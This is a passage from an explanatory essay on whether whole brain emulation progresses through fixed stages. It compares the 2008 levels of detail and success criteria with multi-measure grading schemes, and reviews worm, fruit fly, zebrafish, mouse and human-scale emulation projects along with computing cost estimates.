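The third project replaces a living brain gradually. In Chalmers's version, tiny devices attach to neurons, learn to reproduce what each neuron does, and then take over from it. Chalmers also imagines replacing 1% of the brain each month for 100 months. In month 50, the patient goes to work, remembers childhood holidays and learns new songs. The patient does everything that criteria 3 to 6a describe, but half the brain is still biological, and the other half is a partial emulation, which has no place on the scale. When the devices replace the last piece, the emulation meets all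 these criteria at once.

Criterion 6c may be easiest to meet on this route. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading but unsure whether they would survive being copied all at once. Whether the person survives could therefore depend more on a project's method than on how detailed its model is.

Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that gradual replacement will come first. The devices would have to scan a living, changing brain while connecting to it seamlessly on a scale of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Anyone with that technology could also use it to scan a brain by taking it apart, which would be simpler. Still, the example shows that a project would not have to meet the criteria in order.

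### Projects that stop partway

Many projects might never try to reach the later criteria, because partial results are useful in themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom compare a complete parts list of the brain to genomics, which gave cell biologists large amounts of data. They also expect demand for virtual test animals, which could make biomedical research faster and cheaper. A company that tested drugs on emulated mice would want them to respond as mice typically do, but would have no reason to copy a particular mouse.

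AI is another reason a project might stop. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that efficient simulations of the brain's small circuits and learning rules could be useful for AI. Bostrom thought that work on WBE would probably lead to "neuromorphic AI", which borrows features of the brain without being biologically realistic, before producing even a distorted human-like mind. Human-level AI would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulating brains. Research might still continue, since powerful AI could also speed up neuroscience and help develop WBE for other purposes.

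A project that stops before attempting a human brain has not necessarily failed, unlike a caterpillar that never becomes a butterfly. A company that sells emulated mice, for example, may have had no other goal.

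## Would several measures describe progress better than one scale?

Several measures would describe an emulation better than a single scale, because a model can be very detailed in one respect and crude in another. But they would also make it harder to say which of two projects is ahead, because people with different goals would weigh the measures differently.

Zanichelli and colleagues score brain models in two tables. One has four measures of output, including the range of a model's behaviour and how long it can go on learning. The other has seven measures of structure, including connectivity, plasticity and neuromodulation. The output measures serve roughly the same purpose as the 2008 success criteria, and the structural measures serve the same purpose as the levels of detail. But a model gets a separate grade on each measure, so nobody has to place the whole model on one step.

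### Seven measures of structure

*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, by Schons, regrades the seven structural measures for general readers and names the grades, from "simulation" to "faithful emulation". The numbers below follow the 0 to 3 scoring that Zanichelli and colleagues use for existing models.

| Measure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | No brain, or a tiny circuit | One brain area | Most or all of the brain | The whole brain, with a virtual body |
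| Wiring | Random | Simple rules | Complex rules | A wiring diagram of actual brain tissue |
| Neurons | Undefined units | Non-spiking neurons | Spiking point neurons | Spiking neurons with several compartments |
| Plasticity | Fixed connections | Short-term changes | Medium-term changes | Full growth and pruning of connections |
| Timing | No time steps | Hundreds of milliseconds | Tens of milliseconds | Milliseconds or less |
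| Cell types | One type of neuron | Excitatory and inhibitory neurons | Many subtypes of neuron | Diverse neurons and other cells |
| Neuromodulation | None | One modulator | Several modulators | Interacting systems with feedback |

Excitatory neurons make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. Large language models are simulations, so they belong in the grade 0 column. Beyond grade 3, Schons adds a "complete" emulation with arbitrarily fine resolution on every measure, so the table has no natural upper limit.

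The row for neurons resembles a short stretch of Fiala's list, roughly from level 3 to level 5. Most of the other rows separate things that a level number combines or leaves out. For example, a model with random wiring and a model with the wiring of an actual mouse could both be at level 4, but in Schons's table the wiring would get a 0 in the first model and a 3 in the second.

### The minimum for an emulation

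Zanichelli and colleagues also set a threshold, which they call "minimal brain emulation". A model below it does not count as an emulation at all. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the report, list five requirements. The model must:

- cover approximately all the neurons
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses
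- include a diversity of cell types
- use at least point neurons
- run at the timescale of spikes.

This list omits plasticity and neuromodulation. As the list is worded, a mouse brain model with permanently fixed connections could count as a minimal emulation, even though it could never form a lasting memory and would therefore fail criterion 4 of the 2008 scale.

Zanichelli and colleagues use a threshold only to decide whether a model is the right kind of thing to be an emulation. They treat faithfulness, meaning how well the model's predictions match measurements from a real brain, as a separate quantity. A model could therefore pass the threshold and still predict badly.

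Schons's guide sets a stricter standard, equivalent to grade 3 on every row of the table. It adds plasticity, interacting neuromodulators, neurons with several compartments and a virtual body. Schons calls this a working definition, "since there is no official definition". A third list, in Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, requires a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems, accurate neural activity, and plasticity, but not compartments or a body. A whole-brain model that learned normally but used point neurons might therefore meet the essay's requirements but not the guide's.

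### Choices without natural steps

Linssen and Koene give a more general reason to doubt that one scale could be enough. They argue that a real system has no unique or inherent scale, formulation or level of description. A modeller chooses which features to represent according to what the model is for, then makes many further decisions that affect one another, many of them matters of degree.

Even the label "cell-level" or "protein-level" depends partly on how many variables each component of a model is allowed. In a footnote, Linssen and Koene assume that each component needs between 10 and 1,000. Without some such limit, a modeller could keep adding variables to each cell until a "cell-level" model was equivalent to a protein-level one.

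One example is merging a neuron's compartments, which has no obvious stopping point, partly because the number of compartments needed depends on the test. A simplified neuron might respond correctly to a simple pattern of incoming spikes but wrongly to a complicated one.

The time step, the amount of simulated time between one update and the next, is another example. Modellers often choose it by rule of thumb, and halving it typically doubles the computation.

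Suppose a voltage decays towards zero with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. After 10 milliseconds it should have fallen to 36.8% of its starting value. The simplest way to calculate this is to multiply the voltage by 1 − Δ*t*/10 at every step, where Δ*t* is the length of the step in milliseconds. Two steps of 5 milliseconds give 25.0%, ten steps of 1 millisecond give 34.9%, and a hundred steps of 0.1 milliseconds give 36.6%. The one sharp limit is at 20 milliseconds, and with longer steps the calculated voltage swings more and more widely. Below that limit, accuracy improves smoothly as the steps get shorter, and no step size is the correct one. Linssen and Koene describe a similar effect in whole networks, where steps that are too long make neurons fire in an artificial synchrony that gradually disappears as the steps get shorter.

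Numerical precision is also a matter of degree. Computers normally store the numbers in a model in 64 bits each, but some brain models use 8 bits or fewer, even just one. With 10<sup>15</sup> synapses and one number for each, going from 64 bits to 8 cuts the storage from 8 petabytes to 1.

Storing synaptic strengths in eight bits to save memory can interact badly with other design choices. Eight bits allow 256 values, so if strength runs from 0 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart. If each experience should strengthen a synapse by 0.001, and the program rounds to the nearest value, every change is rounded away and the emulation learns nothing, however accurate its plasticity rule is.

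Schons's table has no row for numerical precision or for the accuracy of the wiring diagram. Linssen and Koene report that manual checks of the fruit fly larva's connectome suggest that the reconstruction missed some synapses. If synapses store memories, such omissions could erase or distort an emulated person's memories. A project can reduce the errors by using more computing time for the reconstruction, but each increase helps less than the last. Two emulations with grade 3 for wiring could therefore differ in how much they remembered.

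More biological detail does not always improve an emulation. Real neurons, for example, depend on a limited supply of oxygen from the blood. Linssen and Koene suggest that omitting this dependence might be hard to notice without special tests, and that including it might even be undesirable.

### Fidelity has no single index

One could ignore all these choices and judge an emulation by its results. Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match those of the real person, and they propose measuring it with a large battery of tests. Some would examine the network, for example its neurons' firing rates, the intervals between spikes and the correlations between cells. Others would examine the person, with mazes, memory tasks, language tests and questions about private memories.

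The aim is to match the original's scores, not to beat them. If the emulation of someone with dyslexia read fluently, that would count against its fidelity.

Linssen and Koene find no universal battery of this kind, and no agreement about which tests are necessary, which overlap or what score is good enough. Results from the network are hard to interpret because nobody yet has a general way to tell what spikes mean. The personal tests could mislead because becoming an upload would be such a great change that a person's goals and personality might shift even if the copy was perfect. Linssen and Koene therefore suggest testing as soon as possible after the procedure. They consider even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient for assessing fidelity.

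An overall index would also have to combine the scores. An employer might care most about working memory and typing speed, while the emulated person's children might care most about shared memories and sense of humour. Linssen and Koene expect people to choose differently, much as they have different standards for their own diet. They think society should agree on a minimum set of tests, but a minimum would not rank the emulations that passed.

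### Two invented emulations

Suppose two teams each emulate a mouse brain. Model A has very detailed neurons and a virtual body, but its connections never change and it has no neuromodulators. Model B has simpler neurons and no body, but its synapses change briefly with use and it includes one neuromodulator. They might score as follows on Schons's grades.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
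| Scale | 3 | 2 |
| Wiring | 3 | 3 |
| Neurons | 3 | 2 |
| Plasticity | 0 | 1 |
| Timing | 3 | 3 |
| Cell types | 3 | 2 |
| Neuromodulation | 0 | 1 |
| Plain total | 15 | 14 |

Models A and B would both plausibly pass the threshold for a minimal emulation, so the threshold does not rank one above the other. Model A would rank higher without any weighting if it did at least as well on every measure and better on at least one, but Model B is ahead on plasticity and neuromodulation.

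The plain total favours A, but a plain total is also a weighting, one in which every measure counts equally. In general, if *w* is the weight of a measure, A comes out ahead only when

*w*(scale) + *w*(neurons) + *w*(cell types) > *w*(plasticity) + *w*(neuromodulation)

With equal weights, Model A leads Model B by 3 to 2. A company that tests sleeping pills might double the weights for plasticity and neuromodulation, since many such drugs act on the brain's chemical signalling. Model B would then lead by 16 to 15. A laboratory studying how mice walk would have good reason to choose weights that keep A ahead, because B has no body.

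The ranking can change even if all seven measures count equally. Adding up grades treats the step from 0 to 1 as worth the same as the step from 2 to 3, but someone might reasonably think that having any plasticity matters more than refining it. If the first step on every measure counts for two points and each later step for one, B wins by 21 to 20.

Such conflicts would be common if grades varied independently. Seven measures with four grades each allow 4<sup>7</sup>, or 16,384, profiles. If someone draws two of these at random, the chance that one is at least as good as the other on every measure is about 7%. Real models are not random draws, so they may be easier to compare, but it may not be possible to rank them without weighting the measures.

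Experiments could supply some of the weights. If researchers wanted a model to predict a mouse's sleep, they could improve one structural measure at a time and see how much the predictions improved. They currently have little evidence to guide them. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that machine learning has scaling laws, which help predict how much a larger model or data set will improve performance. Brain modelling has no comparable rule for how much structural or functional data an accurate model needs. Experiments also could not determine whether predicting sleep matters more than predicting walking, because that depends on what people want the model for.

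### Counting the possible orders

With several measures, a project can also reach the same result by many routes. Going from grade 0 to grade 3 on one measure takes three steps if no grade is skipped, so reaching the top on all seven takes 21 steps, which a project could take one at a time in many different orders.

With only two measures there are six steps, three for wiring and three for neurons, say. A route is fixed once it is clear which three of the six steps improve the wiring, and there are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways to choose them. (The exclamation mark stands for a factorial: 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.) With seven measures the number is

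21!/(3!)<sup>7</sup> ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>14</sup>

which is about 180 trillion. Dividing by 3! for each measure removes the arrangements in which its grades would come in the wrong order. A single scale with the same 21 steps allows exactly one route.

This count includes every logically possible route, and most of them would be impractical. In some, a team obtains the wiring diagram of an actual brain while its model still has no time steps. In others, it perfects the growth and pruning of connections before defining the units they connect as neurons. Practical dependencies would rule out many routes. If the first improvement in wiring had to come before the first improvement in plasticity, for example, only half would remain, or about 90 trillion.

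The exact number of routes means little because it depends on how finely someone grades the measures. With two grades each there would be 5,040 routes, and with five grades each about 6.6 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the lowest grade for neurons blank in their table. If that measure has only three grades and the other six have four, there are about 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> routes. In all of these cases, the definitions of the measures do not impose a single order. An argument for a single order would need evidence about which steps of the work depend on others.

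### The case for keeping one scale

A defender of the 2008 levels could reply that seven short scales have the same fault as one long one, because the grades within each measure are also conventional. The boundaries for timing, at hundreds, tens and single milliseconds, are powers of ten, and Schons's table does not show that brains behave differently at those points. The line between "simple" and "complex" rules for wiring is even vaguer. The number of measures is not settled either, since Zanichelli and colleagues list eleven in their two tables but rate existing models on ten.

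The threshold for a minimal emulation also brings back the kind of cut-off that separate measures were supposed to avoid. Even its simplest part, how much of the brain must be covered, has changed. In one version of the report, a recording covers the whole brain if it captures more than 90% of the neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues' website defines "whole brain" as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A model that included 93% of a fly's neurons would meet the 90% figure but not the 95% one.

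These points are fair, but separate measures still have their main advantage. A badly placed boundary in the timing measure affects only the timing grade. On a single scale, the designer also has to decide whether better timing comes before or after better chemistry, and that decision affects every number on the scale.

A better defence of one scale is that the measures may rise together in practice. A spiking model needs short time steps, so improvements in neurons and timing should often coincide. Better microscopy could both improve the wiring diagram and help identify cell types. If neurons, timing and cell types always rose together, there would in effect be five measures instead of seven, and the number of routes would fall from 180 trillion to about 168 million. If all seven always rose together, there would be one route, and a single number would lose no information. But this would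 not prove that the steps were stages, just as the correlation between children's shoe size and their classification skills did not prove that those skills developed in stages.

Improving some measures makes others worse, however. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares capturing a brain's many physical dimensions to solving a ten-sided Rubik's cube, on which progress on one face disturbs the others. Faster recording means a smaller image, and wider coverage means lower resolution. A team that chose speed might get excellent timing data from one small region but have to guess at the rest of the brain. Modellers with a fixed amount of computing power face a similar choice, because halving the time step uses operations that could have simulated more compartments.

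## In what order have actual projects advanced?

Projects have not followed either scale in order. Izhikevich ran a simulation the size of a human brain in 2005, although nobody has yet mapped a human brain. In 2026 a simulated fly walked, groomed and fed, although its brain model could not learn. But the models that best predict what real neurons do came after researchers had mapped real wiring, which gives the early success criteria some support.

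These projects are only a small test of whether the levels are stages. No project has produced a faithful emulation of any animal, and the projects are not independent examples because they share maps, software and staff.

### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* was the first animal with a complete wiring diagram. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the work took 15 years and was published in 1986. The team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the task, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and 2,000 connections to muscles.

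The map does not quite meet criterion 1b because it combined data from five worms. Researchers have since produced about ten maps of individual worms. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

Working models took much longer. OpenWorm, a community project that began around 2011, built a simulated body and neuron models ranging from simple spiking cells to cells with ion channels. It can simulate basic crawling, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons send signals to the body but receive none from it.

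BAAIWorm, from 2024, completes the loop between the simulated nervous system and body. It models 136 of the worm's 300 or so neurons, each with many compartments, and includes 14 types of ion channel, so it is at level 5. Its simulated body has 96 muscles and follows a chemical trail in a realistic zigzag. Removing the synapses or gap junctions impairs its forward movement, so the simulated wiring contributes to the behaviour.

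The BAAIWorm team checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. The activity of the whole network also resembles recordings from living worms, but this is weaker evidence because the team adjusted the connections until it did. The model omits more than half of the worm's neurons, as well as neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the worm uses heavily. It also doesn't sleep, search for mates or learn which smells go with food, as real worms do. BAAIWorm is therefore a partial emulation, and the success criteria don't cover partial emulations.

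Thirty-eight years passed between the worm's wiring diagram and BAAIWorm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes from the failure to emulate the worm that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information. But the delay may also have other causes. For most of that time nobody could record from many worm neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

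An experiment they describe is better evidence for Deng's view. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often did not spread as expected from the wiring, because some of them travel chemically outside the synapses.

Another group predicted some of the worm's brain activity without using its wiring, through simulation rather than emulation. The group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

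### The fly before its map

Fly researchers modelled the brain before they had a complete map of it. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, from 2019, describes a spiking model with 20,089 neurons and about a million synapses. The model's builders had a large database of neuron images but no full record of which neurons connected, so they used software to predict the connections from the neurons' shapes and positions.

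In 2022 another group used the same database to build a model with realistic ion channels. Both models covered about 15% of the fly's neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, neither was much use for predicting what specific neurons or circuits would do.

The next whole-brain model used simple spiking neurons again and predicted much more, so the sequence was level 4, then level 5, then level 4 again. The third model had a nearly complete brain and real wiring, which evidently mattered more than ion channels.

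### The female brain map and the spiking model

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, October 2024) presented the map that made this possible. The map covers the brain of one adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Correcting the software's tracing of the neurons took about 33 person-years. The map sorts the neurons into more than 8,400 types and predicts which neurotransmitter each one releases.

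This satisfies criterion 1b for the brain, though not for the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It also comes close to criterion 2, the brain database, if the parts list only needs to include neurons and synapses. A stricter list would also include receptors, ion channels and the actual strength of each synapse, all of which the map lacks.

The spiking model appeared on the same day. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 127,400 neurons. The model was probably based on an earlier version of the map, since *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* describes a version with 127,978 neurons, in which most of the missing cells were light-sensing cells from the eyes.

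Every neuron in the model follows the same rule:

*T* d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* − *V*)

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V* is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, *T* is 20 milliseconds, and *g* is the input from other neurons. With no input, the voltage returns to its resting value. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and its voltage resets, so a steady input has to exceed 7 millivolts to make it fire. Each spike from an excitatory neuron increases *g* in the receiving neurons, and each spike from an inhibitory neuron decreases it. The size of the change is the number of synapses multiplied by a single constant. The input then fades within milliseconds.

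That constant is the only free parameter. The team set it using MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it tastes sugar. They took all the other numbers from the map or from earlier research.

The researchers tested the model by activating groups of sensory neurons in it and comparing the results with experiments on living flies. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate that neuron strongly, and recordings confirmed this. The model also correctly predicted that activating a group of taste neurons previously linked to attraction would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis.

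The wiring was responsible for some of this success. When Shiu and colleagues switched on the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second, MN9 fired in every simulation with the real wiring. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations.

The model failed to reproduce the role of Phantom, a neuron in a known feeding circuit. Phantom probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, but every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so there was no activity for Phantom to silence. The model also got a neuron called Usnea wrong. A follow-up experiment suggested that Usnea depends on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out, along with gap junctions and internal states such as hunger.

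The model is at level 4. It does not meet criterion 3, because a brain that is silent by default cannot be asleep or awake.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions, and 91% agreed with the experiments. The predictions concerned particular circuits involved in feeding and grooming, so the 91% does not measure how much of the fly's behaviour or brain activity the model reproduces.

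In 2026, an announcement reposted as Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gave a higher figure, saying that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The news site Futurism then applied this figure to "the motor behavior of the simulated fly". The 2024 model had no simulated body, so it could not have been tested that way.

The 95% probably comes from one part of the 2024 paper, in which the team activated 106 types of neuron one at a time and watched whether the fly raised its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%.

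The test was easier than it sounds because most of the neuron types had no effect. Someone who predicted "no movement" every time would have been right in 92 cases, or 87%. The model did better than that by finding 10 of the 14 types that do move the proboscis, with only one false alarm. Excluding this test, 84% of the model's predictions were correct.

### A simulated body

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems connected the spiking model to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have linked a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a body. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 work, was on the Eon team and also co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation.

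Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. It describes the project as combining existing brain models with an existing body model. In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, walks on and eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals from the body model to the brain model and commands back.

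The commands go through a handful of descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the rest of the body. Two steer, another sets the walking speed, and others trigger grooming. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Separate controllers, which engineers had already trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. Eon Systems compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine.

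The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. They also included a model of the fly's visual system but called its signals "somewhat 'decorative'", because these had little influence on behaviour. Learning, hormones and internal states were largely missing.

The brain model helps decide when the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, but the realistic leg movements come from the controllers. Other researchers had already produced realistic walking and flight in a virtual fly using trained artificial networks that contained no fly wiring. The Eon fly's gait is therefore almost no evidence of how good its brain model is.

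The brain model is still at level 4, but the fly is hard to place on the success criteria because it shows fragments of the species-typical behaviour in criterion 4 without the background activity in criterion 3. Eon Systems warns against treating the result as proof that the brain's structure is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

Experiments on living flies are a better test of a brain model than lifelike movement. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes how researchers used a model based on the fly's wiring to identify ten types of neuron likely to coordinate grooming. When researchers activated one inhibitory type in living flies, they stopped grooming almost immediately, as the model had predicted.

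### The male map and the viral demonstrations

A larger map followed on 3 September 2026. It covers about 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types in the brain and nerve cord of one male fly, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The neck is intact, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs of the same animal. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

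The map is called "complete" because it includes essentially every neuron, though not every connection. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025 preprint) reported that only about 40% of the detected connections had a corrected neuron at both ends. Most of the others lead to fragments that nobody has yet attached to a neuron. The map satisfies criterion 1b for the whole central nervous system, but it is an imperfect basis for criterion 2.

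It also raises a small problem for criterion 4, because an accurate emulation built from the male or female map alone would lack some fruit fly behaviors. Male flies court females by singing with their wings, and about 12% of the neurons in the male brain are wired differently from their female counterparts or exist only in males.

Within days, programmers were using the male map to play video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported versions of Doom and Super Mario 64. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) quotes the Doom programmer explaining that each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, the resulting activity controls the game, and damage in the game triggers two dopamine cells as a training signal.

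The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the trend in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The programmer of the demonstration with Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music, said that the fly had overtrained on one song, could not play others and did not use the visual input much. Other projects trained a very flexible program on top of the fly's wiring, or changed the wiring model itself during training. In those cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point".

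A flexible program is a problem because it can learn to extract useful commands from almost any sufficiently varied activity. Brunton, Abe and colleagues demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* with a deliberately absurd combination. They built a network from the wiring of *C. elegans*, which has no legs, and made a virtual fly walk by training a second network to turn the first network's activity into commands for the fly's body.

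Mineault thinks some real science may come out of the demonstrations. The nerve cord could also greatly help simulations, since it contains the circuits that an embodied model would otherwise have to replace with trained controllers. But no one has uploaded a fly, and a full sensorimotor loop in an intact connectome "remains a research-grade problem".

### Fish and mice

Zebrafish larvae have transparent brains, so researchers could record from about 80% of the brain before anyone had a finished wiring diagram. Zanichelli and colleagues report that several whole larval brains have been scanned in enough detail to show synapses, but that people were still correcting the reconstructions in 2025. Most models of the fish therefore started from recordings of activity, while the leading fly models started from wiring diagrams.

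The mouse is much further behind. The largest dense map covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, almost as many as a fly's whole brain, and software has detected 523 million synapses among them. But people have corrected the software's tracings of only a small fraction of the neurons, and many of the connections run to or from parts of the brain outside the block. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate that a complete mouse map will take 10 to 15 years.

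Modellers have built cortical circuits with detailed electrical properties, using software to infer connections that nobody has observed. These models are at about level 5. Their neurons are more detailed than the fly model's, but less of their wiring comes from observation. They represent only pieces of cortex, which the success criteria don't cover.

### Human-scale simulations

The largest brain simulations are based on the least data. The best synaptic map of human tissue covers about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report, people had fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 neurons, out of roughly 16,000 cells identified in the map.

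Simulations on large clusters of graphics processors have approached the size of a human brain. Like Izhikevich's 2005 simulation, they use simplified neurons and do not follow any real person's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues rightly treat them as feasibility tests, since they show whether the hardware can run a simulation of that size. The main limits are now memory and the speed of communication between processors, not computing power. These simulations are at level 4, like the fly model, but meet none of the success criteria.

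### How the models scored

Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all of them, and some features were missing from every model.

Like the two invented mouse models, BAAIWorm and the fly spiking model are each ahead of the other on some measures. BAAIWorm has more detailed neurons and a body, but it includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons. The fly model includes 91.5% of the neurons in the finished female map, but it treats every neuron as a single point with the same electrical properties. Neither model represents neuropeptides.

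### Does the record look like a series of stages?

The table puts the main projects in order of date. The placements follow the wording of the 2008 scales and are approximate.

| Year | Project | Source of the wiring | Level of detail | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Worm map | Five worms combined | No model | Nearly 1b |
| 2005 | Izhikevich's human-scale simulation | Generated by the program | 4 | None |
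| 2019 | Partial fly model | Estimated from neurons' shapes | 4 | None |
| 2022 | Partial fly model with ion channels | Estimated from neurons' shapes | 5 | None |
| 2024 | Female fly brain map | One fly | No model | 1b, and roughly 2 |
| 2024 | Fly spiking model | The female map | 4 | Between 2 and 3 |
| 2024 | BAAIWorm | Worm maps, with fitted connection strengths | 5 | None (partial emulation) |
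| 2026 | Eon Systems' fly | The female map | 4, plus trained controllers | Parts of 4 without 3 |
| 2026 | Male fly map | One fly | No model | 1b, and roughly 2 |

Projects have not moved steadily toward higher levels of detail. Researchers have gone back and forth between levels 4 and 5 for two decades, and nobody had to finish a coarse model of an animal before starting a finer one. Most of the progress in modeling the fly came from better wiring data, which the level numbers do not measure.

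The success criteria fit the order of events somewhat better. The fly project went from a scan to something like a database and then to a running model, as the 2008 table would suggest. Sebastian Seung, one of the leaders of the female map, said in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that models like these are the beginning of "an entirely new field, which is connectome-based brain simulation". The comparison with the earlier fly models and the shuffling test both suggest that good predictions required the wiring, and that the order was not just a matter of definition.

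However, the wiring was not enough for the worm, and the fly's behaviour has not followed the order of criteria 3 and 4. A defender of the stage reading could reasonably object that the Eon fly has not reached any part of criterion 4, because trained controllers produce its movements. On that view, no project has reached criterion 3, so the record cannot show whether the later criteria come in order.

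Cost explains the order of progress across species more simply than stages do. Researchers finished mapping the worm before the fly, and the fly before the mouse, mainly because smaller brains are cheaper to map. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. If costs keep falling, a mouse project would not need to follow the same steps as the fly project.

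### What animals cannot show about a human project

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many as the male fly's nervous system. If correcting a human map took as much labour per neuron as correcting the fly's, it would take about 23 million years of work. Better software will greatly reduce this, but the fly's sequence of scanning, correcting and then modelling may still be impractical for a human brain.

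Fly brains are also unusually alike. Mineault notes that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does, whereas learning determines much more in the mammalian cortex. Even in flies, Dorkenwald and colleagues report high variability in the mushroom body, a region needed for learning about smells. A model that gives every synapse the same strength might capture how flies in general respond to sugar, but the same kind of model of a person's brain might lose nearly everything that person remembers.

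Researchers could test criterion 5 in flies to some extent, because individual flies have stable habits, such as a tendency to turn left. None of the fly models here has been tested this way. Success would still be poor evidence that a human personality could be copied, and no experiment on a fly could establish whether a human emulation would be conscious or the same person as the original.

The methods of testing may not work for humans either. Shiu and colleagues could check their predictions by using light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off in flies. Nobody could do the same throughout the brain of a person who hoped to be emulated, so a human project would have to rely much more on what researchers had already learned from other brains.

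## When is the scale a fair simplification, and when does it mislead?

The levels of detail are a fair simplification when each number stands for a worked example, as in estimates of computing costs. They mislead when people do arithmetic with the numbers. The success criteria help describe what a project has achieved, but they are a poor guide to which emulations deserve protection from suffering.

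### Estimating resources

The levels of detail work best for estimating computing requirements, which is what Sandberg and Bostrom mainly use them for. For each level, they guess how many things a model of a human brain would have to track, how many operations each one needs per time step, and how many time steps make up a second. Multiplying these three numbers gives the computing power needed to run the model as fast as a brain.

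| | Level 4 (spiking) | Level 5 (electrophysiology) | Level 6 (metabolome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model tracks | 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>15</sup> connections | 10<sup>15</sup> compartments, with 10 quantities each | 10<sup>16</sup> compartments, with 100 metabolites each |
| Time steps per second | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Operations per second | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
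| Memory, in terabytes | 8,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Earliest year $1 million buys the computing power (supercomputer trend) | 2019 | 2033 | 2044 |
| The same, on the trend for ordinary computers | 2042 | 2068 | 2087 |

The dates are extrapolated from trends up to 2008, so they are now only of historical interest, but the gaps between them are still useful. A tenfold increase in computing power per dollar took 3.7 years for supercomputers and 6.4 years for ordinary computers. At those rates, needing level 5 instead of level 4 would delay emulation by 14 years on supercomputers or 26 years on ordinary computers.

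Rough numbers are good enough for this purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a tenfold error shifts a predicted date by only about five years. Their table seems to contain an error of that size at level 4, where 10 operations per connection per time step would make 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, not the 10<sup>18</sup> listed.

The estimates also leave out the simulated body and its surroundings, but including them would add little. Sandberg and Bostrom think a convincing environment would take several hundred trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of the level 4 figure.

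The levels are less informative about scanning, because the Oxford workshop settled on the same resolution for levels 4 to 6. Sandberg and Bostrom also estimate that storing a full electron microscope map of a human brain would take about a billion terabytes, 100,000 times the memory of a level 5 model.

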